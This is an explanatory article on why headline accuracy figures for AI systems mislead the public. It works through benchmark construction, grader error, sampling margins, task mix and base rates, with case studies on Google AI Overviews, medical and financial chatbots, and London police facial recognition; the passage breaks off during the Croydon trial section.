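# Communicating AI reliability to the public without misleading accuracy figures

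## What an accuracy figure measures

An accuracy figure is the share of test cases in which a grader, either a person or an AI model, marked an AI system's output correct. If a system answers 1,000 questions and the grader accepts 900 of the answers, its accuracy is 90%. Developers, testing bodies, police forces and journalists often sum up a system with a single headline figure, such as "98% accurate" or "wrong one time in ten". What that figure means depends mostly on which cases the testers chose, which version of the system they ran, and what the grader counted as correct.

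Many published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Developers report these scores when they release a model, and independent groups compare them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from outside sources, for researchers, practitioners and policymakers. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

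People use accuracy scores to answer different questions. An engineer wants to know which of two models to build on, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* notes that benchmark scores increasingly inform that choice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. These buyers want to know whether a system will do well enough on their own cases. A policymaker may care mostly about how fast the technology is changing. Someone who has just asked a chatbot about a medicine wants to know whether that one answer is right. A score on test cases that someone else chose is most useful to the engineer and least useful to the person asking about the medicine.

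### From test cases to a percentage

Suppose an energy company wants to advertise a chatbot that answers questions about household bills. Its staff choose 1,000 questions from last year's customer emails, after throwing out a few hundred that seemed too muddled to use. They run the current version of the chatbot on the 1,000 questions. A grader compares each answer with a billing expert's answer and marks 900 correct, so the company prints "90% accurate".

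Each of those steps can change the accuracy figure, and the choice of cases does so even on well-known benchmarks. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and almost a third of all its questions asked for a date. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removed near-duplicates, rebalanced the topics and corrected wrong answer keys, and it reports the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each stage. The score ranged from 54.0 to 58.4. It combines the share correct among all questions with the share correct among those the model attempted, so it is close to accuracy but not identical. The last stage dropped questions that every leading model got right, to leave future models room to improve, and this alone lowered the score from 58.4 to 55.6.

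A model's accuracy also depends on the set-up, including the wording of its instructions, its settings and the company whose servers run it. The scores of agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions with software tools, can also depend heavily on the program surrounding the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that swapping this program changed the scores of two 2025 models on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. When Anthropic varied only the computing resources on another agent benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the score was 6 points higher with the most generous allocation than with the tightest.

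An accuracy figure depends on which total the evaluator divides by. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of technical trouble. A hypothetical system that solved 334 of them would score 70% out of 477 and 67% out of 500. Evaluators also differ in how many tries they allow. A system that solves a task 60% of the time will solve it at least once in three independent tries about 94% of the time, and either percentage could appear in a headline.

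A customer who reads "90% accurate" on the energy company's website cannot tell which emails the staff threw out, whether the chatbot on the site is still the version they tested, how many tries it had or who marked its answers. Under official guidance, evaluators should keep these details with the score. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) recommends pairing every accuracy measurement with a realistic test set and an account of the method. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government bodies that work on AI testing, describes average accuracy as useful for headline comparisons but insufficient alone. It tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the settings and the grader's logs.

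### The four outcomes of a yes/no system

A system is easiest to grade when it can give only two outputs. For example, a hypothetical tool flags texts as AI-written, and its maker tests it on 10,000 texts, 500 of which are AI-written. Each text falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is AI-written and whether the tool flags it.

| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
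| **Flagged** | 450 (true positives) | 190 (false positives) | 640 |
| **Not flagged** | 50 (false negatives) | 9,310 (true negatives) | 9,360 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Four percentages come out of this table, and they differ in what they divide by:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all cases that the tool sorted correctly: (450 + 9,310) / 10,000, or 97.6%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the tool flagged: 450 / 500, or 90%. Machine learning researchers often call it recall.
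- The **false positive rate** is the share of cases without the condition that the tool wrongly flagged: 190 / 9,500, or 2%. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which is 98% here.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 450 / 640, or about 70%. Another name for it is precision.

The maker could truthfully advertise 97.6%, 98% or 90%. A student whose essay the tool has flagged needs the positive predictive value of 70%, which means that three in ten flagged texts were written by the people who submitted them. This value also changes with how common AI-written texts are, while sensitivity and specificity stay roughly stable for a given test, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in *What do we need to know about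 accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) that overall accuracy is "not a particularly useful measure" until someone breaks it down by type of error.

Filling in the table also requires knowing which texts are AI-written. In medicine, the result that counts as true used to be called the "gold standard". *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* reports that writers increasingly prefer "reference standard", because the supposedly definitive test may itself be doubtful. Some tasks may have no fact to check against. The ICO points out that if a system sorts social media posts into offensive and inoffensive, a high score may show only that it matches the average opinion of the people who labelled the posts.

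### Grading an open-ended answer

A chatbot's answers are hard to score as simply right or wrong, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and an answer can also be half right, hedged, or right with a false detail added. Test designers can avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions, but few people ask a chatbot to answer those. Otherwise, they need a grader that can read written answers, guided by a rubric (a written list of what an answer must contain).

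One SimpleQA question asks how many stars an hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. The answer key gives 200. A model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. Haas and colleagues had the benchmark's AI grader mark each answer ten times, and the answers it marked inconsistently included approximate ones like this. They then replaced single numbers in the answer key with acceptable ranges. On the same 1,073 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 56.5 to 58.4. SimpleQA also has a third mark, "not attempted", for responses that don't commit to an answer, and the headline figure depends on how the evaluator counts them.

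Since people are slow and expensive, AI models now do much of this grading. An AI grader is itself a yes/no system, with its own sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and false positive rate (the share of incorrect answers it accepts). *Beyond Case Law*, a 2026 paper on legal question answering, reports that human raters who checked an AI grader's marks on answers by the model GPT-4o agreed with 88.3% of them. In 10.8% of cases the AI grader rejected an answer the humans thought correct, and in only 0.9% it accepted one they thought wrong. So GPT-4o's accuracy was 72.0% by the human marks and 62.1% by the AI grader's.

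Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the general rule. Write *a* for the true accuracy, *s* for the grader's sensitivity and *f* for its false positive rate. The grader accepts a share *s* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the incorrect ones, so the expected score is

score = *s* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers (*s*) and 30% of incorrect ones (*f*), a system with a true accuracy (*a*) of 50% will score about 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% will score about 84%. An imperfect grader thus tends to overstate the accuracy of weak systems and understate that of strong ones, with the crossover at 75% in this example. Evaluators can correct the score with the formula *a* = (score − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), but they must first estimate *s* and *f* from answers that humans have also graded.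 In one case that Lee and colleagues worked through, it took about 200 such answers to narrow the 95% interval for true accuracy to less than 10 percentage points.

When the same grader marks two systems, its errors cancel only in part. If it treats both systems' answers alike, the better system should still come out ahead, but the gap between their scores shrinks (to 60% of its true size with the grader above). If the grader is harsher on one system's answers, the comparison can flip. In a worked example in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of a quarter of a point because the grader is three points less sensitive to the new version's answers. Using a stronger AI model as the grader reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked AI graders to pick the better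 of two answers, then swapped the order of the answers. The weakest grader changed its verdict in 32% of cases, and one of the stronger ones did so in 14.7%.

### The margin of sampling error

Even with a perfect grader, a different 1,000 emails would have given a slightly different score. Statisticians measure this luck of the draw by the standard error, which for a score made of right and wrong answers is

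standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of cases. A 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. For the energy company *p* is 0.9 and *n* is 1,000, so the standard error is √(0.09 / 1,000), or about 0.0095, and the margin is about 1.9 percentage points either way. The company could fairly say "90%, give or take 2". With 100 emails the margin would have been almost 6 points; to halve it, a tester needs four times as many cases.

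Small benchmarks give imprecise scores. GPQA-Diamond, a much-cited science benchmark, has only 198 questions. When Epoch AI tested one model on it with different instructions and settings, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce.

The formula holds only for independent cases. If ten of the emails come from one customer with an unusual tariff, they count as closer to one case than to ten. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, allowed for this kind of dependence when recalculating the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

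The margin of error also depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The 1.9-point margin applies to generalized accuracy. An evaluator interested only in the fixed set of questions can report a narrower margin, because it needs to account for chance variation in the system's answers but not in the selection of questions.

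Neither margin accounts for test cases drawn from the wrong pool. If the company's archive holds emails only from customers who pay by direct debit, the score describes only those customers. Testing 100,000 emails from that archive would shrink the margin to 0.2 points, but the score may still be well off for everyone else. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 language model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which found that 27% drew at least partly on whatever cases were convenient. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so most readers do not get even the margin that is easy to compute.

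A larger sample does not correct a grader's bias, and differences in test set-up add uncertainty beyond the sampling margin. Anthropic suggests treating leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points between agents with scepticism until someone has matched the testing conditions.

### Accuracy and reliability

People who hear "90% accurate" usually want to know whether they can rely on the system. NIST distinguishes reliability from accuracy. It adopts a standard definition of accuracy as closeness to the true value, or to the value accepted as true. The same standard defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. For a member of the public, those conditions include the questions they ask, how they ask them, and when.

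Two systems with the same accuracy can differ a lot in how predictable their errors are. Suppose one company's billing chatbot fails on every question about solar panels and on nothing else, while another company's fails on a random tenth of all questions. If a tenth of the test questions are about solar panels, both score 90%. Customers of the first company can learn to phone about solar panels and trust the chatbot otherwise (and those without panels never see an error), but customers of the second have to double-check every answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues make this argument about AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and an average success rate can't show any of these.

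A system can also become less reliable after it is tested. Tariffs change and customers start asking about new things, so a score from March may be too high by October. The ICO therefore tells organisations to keep measuring a system after they put it into use, and to do so more often when a wrong output could have a greater effect on someone.

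## Tested tasks and the tasks people bring

The billing chatbot that fails only on solar panels scores 90% because one test question in ten is about solar panels. A customer who has just installed panels and asks about little else will find the same chatbot wrong most of the time. The results differ because testers choose one task mix (the proportions in which different kinds of task occur) for the test, while each user brings their own.

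### Overall accuracy as a weighted average

Suppose the tasks in a test fall into *k* types. Overall accuracy is the sum, over all the types, of each type's share of the test times the system's accuracy on that type:

overall accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ,

where each *w* is a share (the shares add up to 1) and each *a* is an accuracy.

A hypothetical system correctly answers 98% of easy lookups, such as the capital of Norway, and 60% of obscure ones, such as the year a small museum opened.

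| Task mix | Calculation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test with equal numbers of each | 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 60 | 79% |
| User whose questions are 90% easy | 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 | 94.2% |
| User whose questions are 90% obscure | 0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 60 | 63.8% |

The developer would publish an accuracy of 79%, but the first user gets a wrong answer about once in 17 questions and the second more than once in three.

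The mix of questions can also change which of two systems looks better. A second system that gets 94% of easy questions and 75% of obscure ones right would score 84.5% on the even test, more than 5 points above the first system. But it would be worse for the user with mostly easy questions, getting 92.1% right compared with the first system's 94.2%.

If the developer publishes the accuracy for each type of question, readers can weight the figures by how often they ask each type. This only works if the types are narrow enough. Someone who asks obscure questions about drug doses can't assume that 60% accuracy on museum dates applies to them. Some distinctions are also easy to overlook, such as the language of the question. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an audit of six chatbots on news from six regional BBC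 services. The chatbots did worse on Hindi questions and leaned on English-language sources even for news in other languages. An average over all six regions would not show a Hindi speaker either problem.

### Google's AI Overviews and SimpleQA

Since 2024, Google has put AI-written summaries called AI Overviews at the top of its search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to find out how often they are right. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Times article as syndicated in the Miami Herald, reports that they were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3.

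Oumi's software ran a Google search in a browser for each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, took a screenshot of the overview, turned it into text and downloaded the passages it cited. If no overview appeared, the software waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer, and HallOumi++, Oumi's own model, checked whether the cited passages supported each sentence of the overview. Oumi analysed only queries for which it could locate every cited passage, so the results apply only to overviews with usable citations.

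The human check on these AI graders was small. On a sample of 25 accurate overviews, Oumi reports that HallOumi had a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of about 3%. Oumi gives no such rates for the grader that decided correctness, which it identifies as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. A slight bias in that grader would matter because the measured error rate is only 9%. If it rejected 3% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, the true accuracy would be 0.91 / 0.97, or about 94%, and nearly a third of the reported errors would be grading mistakes.

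Mistakes in the answer key could have a similar effect. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA, estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty, based on a third person's answers to 1,000 of them. Some were ambiguous, some had more than one right answer, and reputable sources disagreed on others. An overview could give a defensible answer to such a question and still be marked wrong. But the grader checked only the answer to the question asked, so an overview that gave the right year and added a false detail still counted as correct.

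Oumi also reports a much lower figure, the 39% of overviews that were both correct and fully supported, meaning that the cited passages backed every claim in them. The passages supported 67% of individual claims. Between the two tests, the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%, so the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from roughly 54% to 40%, even though accuracy rose by 6 points.

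An unsupported claim may still be true, and Oumi concedes that Gemini may have used parts of the cited pages that Oumi didn't check. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an independent study from March and April, found 11.0% of claims unsupported, while Oumi found a third. The study started from 55,393 trending search queries instead of SimpleQA, so the gap could come from the questions, the graders or both.

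Oumi also has a commercial interest in reporting a high rate of unsupported claims, because that is good advertising for a claim checker. It sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, and it invites readers to sign up for free credits in its account of the test. Outsiders can't repeat that part of the test with the same grader because Oumi has not released HallOumi++. Commercial interest is less of a concern for the 91% figure, since the questions, the answer key and the grader all came from OpenAI, although OpenAI does compete with Google.

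Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and that its questions are unlike what people search for on Google. According to Oumi, Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 questions that Google's own researchers made. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. This reasonably answers the complaint about errors, since Haas and colleagues report 55.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA and 55.6 on SimpleQA Verified. It doesn't address the complaint about what people search for, but SimpleQA Verified has the same weakness, because Haas and colleagues drew it from the same pool of questions and, at several stages, favoured those that leading models had got wrong.

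Google is right that SimpleQA is a strange sample of what people ask. Its question writers saw four OpenAI models' answers to each question and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. Haas and colleagues describe the resulting questions as mostly niche knowledge. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that this screening pushes the failure rate up. If everyday searches contain more easy questions, overviews should be accurate on more than 91% of those searches.

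I would be too quick, however, to conclude that 91% is a lower limit.

 

SimpleQA's other rules make it easier for a search engine. Wei and colleagues required every question to have a single indisputable answer that never changes, with evidence from at least two websites. But many real searches are about very recent events. The Times article opens with a data analyst in Toronto who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google showed an overview stating that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a news article about it. SimpleQA has no questions like this because they all had to be answerable as of the end of 2023. Accuracy on everyday searches could therefore be higher or lower than 91%.

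The Times also cited Google's own figure that Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time. This matches a result from Google DeepMind (2025), which reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified. That test measures what a model can recall without searching. AI Overviews draw on search results, so the 28% is a poor guide to how often they are wrong. Some of the 28% may also be responses marked "not attempted" rather than wrong answers.

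### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The most alarming number in the coverage was an extrapolation. Google processes more than 5 trillion searches a year, and the Miami Herald copy of the article concludes that it gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The calculation has three factors:

wrong overviews per hour = searches per hour × share of searches that show an overview × share of overviews that are wrong.

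Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This calculation assumes that every search showed an overview, and it takes the 9% from SimpleQA.

Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of all searches show an overview and arrived at 616 million errors a day, or about 26 million an hour. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports a measured share of 13.7% for its trending queries. The table below combines these shares with two error rates, the 9% from SimpleQA and, for illustration only, the hypothetical system's 2% on easy lookups.

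| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong per hour at a 9% error rate | Wrong per hour at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 11 million |
| 50% (Chandler) | 26 million | 5.7 million |
| 13.7% (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*) | 7.0 million | 1.6 million |

Trending queries are not a fair sample of all searches either. An overview appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions, so the share of all searches that show one depends on how many people type questions and how many type the name of a website. Every figure in the table is still very large, and it seems safe to say that Google shows over a million wrong overviews an hour if the error rate is near 2%. The test can't support the assumptions needed to reach "tens of millions."

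A count like this mostly reflects how many people use Google. An individual user cannot tell from it how likely the next answer is to be wrong, or whether they would do better without the overview. The Decoder notes that the study did not compare the overviews with ordinary search results, which also contain errors.

### Medical advice with a person in the loop

Reweighting a test's results assumes that people describe their problem to the system as fully as the testers did. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults that examined what happens when people don't.

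Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a patient at home with symptoms and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

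When researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

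In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, largely because people left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the user supplied more later. Accuracy was also lost at the end, when people had to pick from the model's suggestions. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and the participants' final lists were hardly more accurate. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages; one was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

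The usual tests that don't involve real users would not have predicted this. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, covering the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with an AI model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but how well they did on a given scenario was unrelated to how well real people did on it.

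The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best ones, so its percentages don't describe a chatbot of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it's unclear whether people using them would do better too. The participants worked from a written case, whereas someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, so a longer list had a better chance. This may account for some of the gap between the models and the participants, who named only 1.33 conditions on average.

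### How two tests arrived at 57% and 86%

In September 2026, two companies published tests, one on money and one on shopping, that made chatbots look very unreliable. Both headline figures depend heavily on the choice of questions and the grading rule.

The first came from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), which put 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings to 18 AI models. Saturn sells AI software to financial advice firms. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn ran each question five times and found an average accuracy of 43%, excluding one retired model. The headline was based on the other 57%.

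An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Passing gets harder as the number of required points grows. If a model gets each point right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass a question with five points 77% of the time, one with ten points 60% of the time and one with twenty points 36% of the time.

Omissions made up most of the failures. Randall classes 37.1% of failures as incomplete in some general way and 18.4% as lacking a required figure, limit or deadline. Together these come to about 32% of all answers, if each failed answer falls under only one type. Made-up rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or roughly 3.5% of all answers. A strict standard is defensible for financial advice, because omitting something like a tax deadline can be costly. But many readers will take "wrong" to mean that the chatbot said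 something false.

The average accuracy also depended on the mix of questions. The models scored 54% on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 12% on the hard ones, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. A larger share of hard questions would have lowered the average for the same models. The average gives each of the 17 models equal weight, but people use particular models. According to Randall, the best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time, and the worst free one, Claude Haiku 4.5, passed 18%.

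Which?, the UK consumer organisation, tested chatbots on 15 common money questions, chosen using search trends. It gave each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, including accuracy and clarity. Under this scheme, an answer that omits a deadline loses some points, whereas Saturn would fail it outright.

The failure rate for the same answers can vary widely with the grading rule. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that four chatbots' answers to election questions failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, while nearly 36% contained a factual error.

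A headline about the shopping test changed what the number counted. Product.ai, a startup whose business is checking product claims, asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity the same 220 questions, five times each. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that 86% of the questions produced a repeatable factual conflict, meaning a contradiction on some easily checked detail. Cawley's *Study* (2026), on the technology site Tech.co, reported instead that AI models were wrong 86% of the time.

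A question could count towards the 86% even if most of the answers to it were right. Suppose each of the eight versions gave a wrong answer to a random 22% of the questions. All eight would be right on only 0.78⁸, or about 14%, of them, and the other 86% would have at least one wrong answer to conflict with the rest. This example shows how far below 86% the chatbots' error rate could be, but 22% is not an estimate of that rate, because real errors tend to cluster on the same difficult questions. Answers conflicted on 97% of the questions that compared two products and 75% of the plain factual ones.

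The same study also measured price accuracy, which is closer to what a shopper would want to know. Of the 913 prices that Product.ai could check, 85% matched the current listing. The News International reports that the wrong prices were off by a median of $300.

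## Base rates and the choice of denominator

For a system that answers yes or no, the most important feature of the task mix is the base rate, which is how common the thing it looks for is among the cases it examines. The maker of the hypothetical detector of AI-written texts tested it at a base rate of 5%. Suppose a school and a magazine buy it. Half of the school's essays are AI-written, but only one in a hundred of the magazine's submissions is. Nearly every flag at the school will be correct, while most of the writers it flags at the magazine will have written their work themselves.

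### From a flag to a probability

The detector flags 90% of AI-written texts (its sensitivity, *s*) and 2% of human-written ones (its false positive rate, *f*). Write *b* for the base rate. Among all texts, a share *b* × *s* are AI-written and flagged, and a share (1 − *b*) × *f* are human-written and flagged. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are right, is therefore

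positive predictive value = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

This is a case of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The calculation is easier to follow as counts out of 10,000 texts, a format researchers call natural frequencies.

| Base rate | AI-written texts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Accuracy | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
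| 50% (school) | 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 94% | 98% |
| 5% (maker's test) | 500 | 450 | 190 | 97.6% | 70% |
| 1% (magazine) | 100 | 90 | 198 | 97.9% | 31% |

As AI-written texts become rarer, the detector's accuracy rises even though a larger share of its flags are wrong. Accuracy is a weighted average of its results on AI-written texts (90% right) and human-written texts (98% right), so it moves toward 98% as the share of human-written texts grows. At the magazine, a tool that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, which is higher than the detector's accuracy.

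The same rule is shorter in terms of odds, since a flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by *s* / *f*, which is 45 here, whatever the base rate. For a text at the magazine, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 45 to 99, which is a probability of 31%. A flag is as likely to be wrong as right when one text in 46 is AI-written. At the magazine's low base rate, reducing false positives helps much more than catching more AI-written texts. Perfect sensitivity would raise the probability from 31% to only 34%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 48%.

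A magazine editor rarely knows the base rate, but can estimate it from the share of submissions that the tool flags:

*b* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

This formula also corrects a benchmark score for an imperfect grader. If the tool flags 2.88% of submissions, the estimate is 1%. If it flags 2%, the estimate is zero, and the editor has reason to suspect that every flag is wrong. The estimate's accuracy depends on the maker's figures for *s* and *f*, which may not hold for short stories if the maker tested the tool on student essays.

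When the base rate is high, a useless system can also have high accuracy. The ICO gives the example of an inbox where 90% of incoming emails are spam. A filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate, but it blocks every genuine email. Its sensitivity is also high, at 100%, and 90% of the emails it labels as spam are spam. The problem shows only in the false positive rate, which is 100%.

### London's false alert rate

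Police use of live facial recognition involves far lower base rates. A camera films passers-by, and software gives each face a similarity score against every photograph on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If a score passes a set threshold, the system sends an alert. According to the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*, an officer then compares the two images and decides whether they match.

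The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) covers the year to September 2025 in London. The force scanned over three million faces and wrongly flagged 10 people, a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which it calls "exceptionally low". A briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, adds that the system produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were true, and that the alerts led to 962 arrests. Several different rates can be calculated from these figures.

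| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false alerts / 3 million faces | 0.0003%, or about 1 in 300,000 | How likely is a passer-by to set off a false alert? |
| 10 false alerts / 2,077 alerts | 0.48%, or about 1 in 208 | How likely is an alert to be wrong? |
| 962 arrests / 2,077 alerts | 46% | How often does an alert end in an arrest? |
| 962 arrests / 3 million faces | About 1 in 3,100 | How many faces do the police scan for each arrest? |

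Someone deciding whether to walk down a street with cameras needs the rate per face. An officer who has just received an alert, or anyone else judging how much suspicion it justifies, needs the rate per alert. The public and politicians need the rates per arrest to decide whether the arrests are worth the scanning and the cost.

The rate per face is a legitimate figure, and the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, defines the false alert rate this way. But it can look tiny even when many alerts are wrong. The College advises that the rate should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios. If the Metropolitan Police (the Met) had a rate of exactly 0.1%, three million faces would have produced 3,000 false alerts alongside the 2,067 true ones, and 59% of all alerts would have been wrong.

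The force did far better than that, with 99.5% of its alerts correct. About one face in 1,500 set off a true alert, so the base rate was much lower than the magazine's, but most alerts were still correct because the false positive rate was even lower than the base rate. The rarity of wanted people is therefore not enough to show that most alerts are false. Most may have been false in earlier use. South West Londoner reports that the Met's rate of false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, percentages that make sense only as shares of alerts.

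The share of faces that trigger a false alert and the share of alerts that are false can also differ within a single day. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of every session, lists a false alert rate of 0.028% for Cricklewood Broadway on 3 August, when one of the six alerts was false. Very small percentages are also easy to misprint. For a session in Uxbridge on 1 October, the log gives one false alert among 12,308 faces as 0.00008%, but the correct figure is 0.008%.

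Other forces choose whichever denominator makes the result look better. Police in Western Australia reported nine incorrect alerts among 1,380,882 scans as an error rate of 0.00065%, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Civil Liberties Australia disputes the calculation. The trial led to 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If each of these outcomes came from a separate alert and there were no other correct alerts, about 3% of alerts were wrong. Sussex Police divided by alerts instead. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that the force called its system "100 percent" accurate because all 61 alerts were correct. With so few alerts, the data are compatible with a long-run error rate of up to about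 5% of alerts.

British Transport Police leaves the denominator unclear when its FAQ cites the Met's experience that "approximately 1 in 230,000 recognitions" are incorrect. The 230,000 almost certainly refers to faces, because the Met's error rate per match was about 1 in 208 in 2024–25, but a reader could easily take "recognitions" to mean matches.

### The dispute over the Met's results

Big Brother Watch (2025), a campaign group, objects to the scanning of over three million people and calls the technology a "mass surveillance tool", but does not dispute the number of false alerts. It also points out that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. This is compatible with 99.5% of alerts being true, because a true alert means only that the person was on the watchlist. Watchlists include people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop to check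 that they are keeping to their conditions. The alert still counts as true if the officers find nothing wrong.

The Met's case rests on the arrests and on how little happened to the people it wrongly flagged. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests were for offences involving violence against women and girls. Officers did not stop four of the 10 people wrongly flagged, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none of them. The Met also says it immediately deletes the biometric data of passers-by who are not wanted.

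A false alert can have worse consequences. In February 2024, before the year the report covers, a camera misidentified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, and officers stopped him. South West Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents.

Both sides can accept all the figures in the table and still disagree. Even a system with no false alerts would scan thousands of people for each arrest, so better accuracy would not answer Big Brother Watch's main objection.

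### Croydon and the railway stations

Two trials in London show that the rate per face is a poor measure of whether a system finds anyone. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police ran cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras in 24 operations, with 173 arrests and one false alert.

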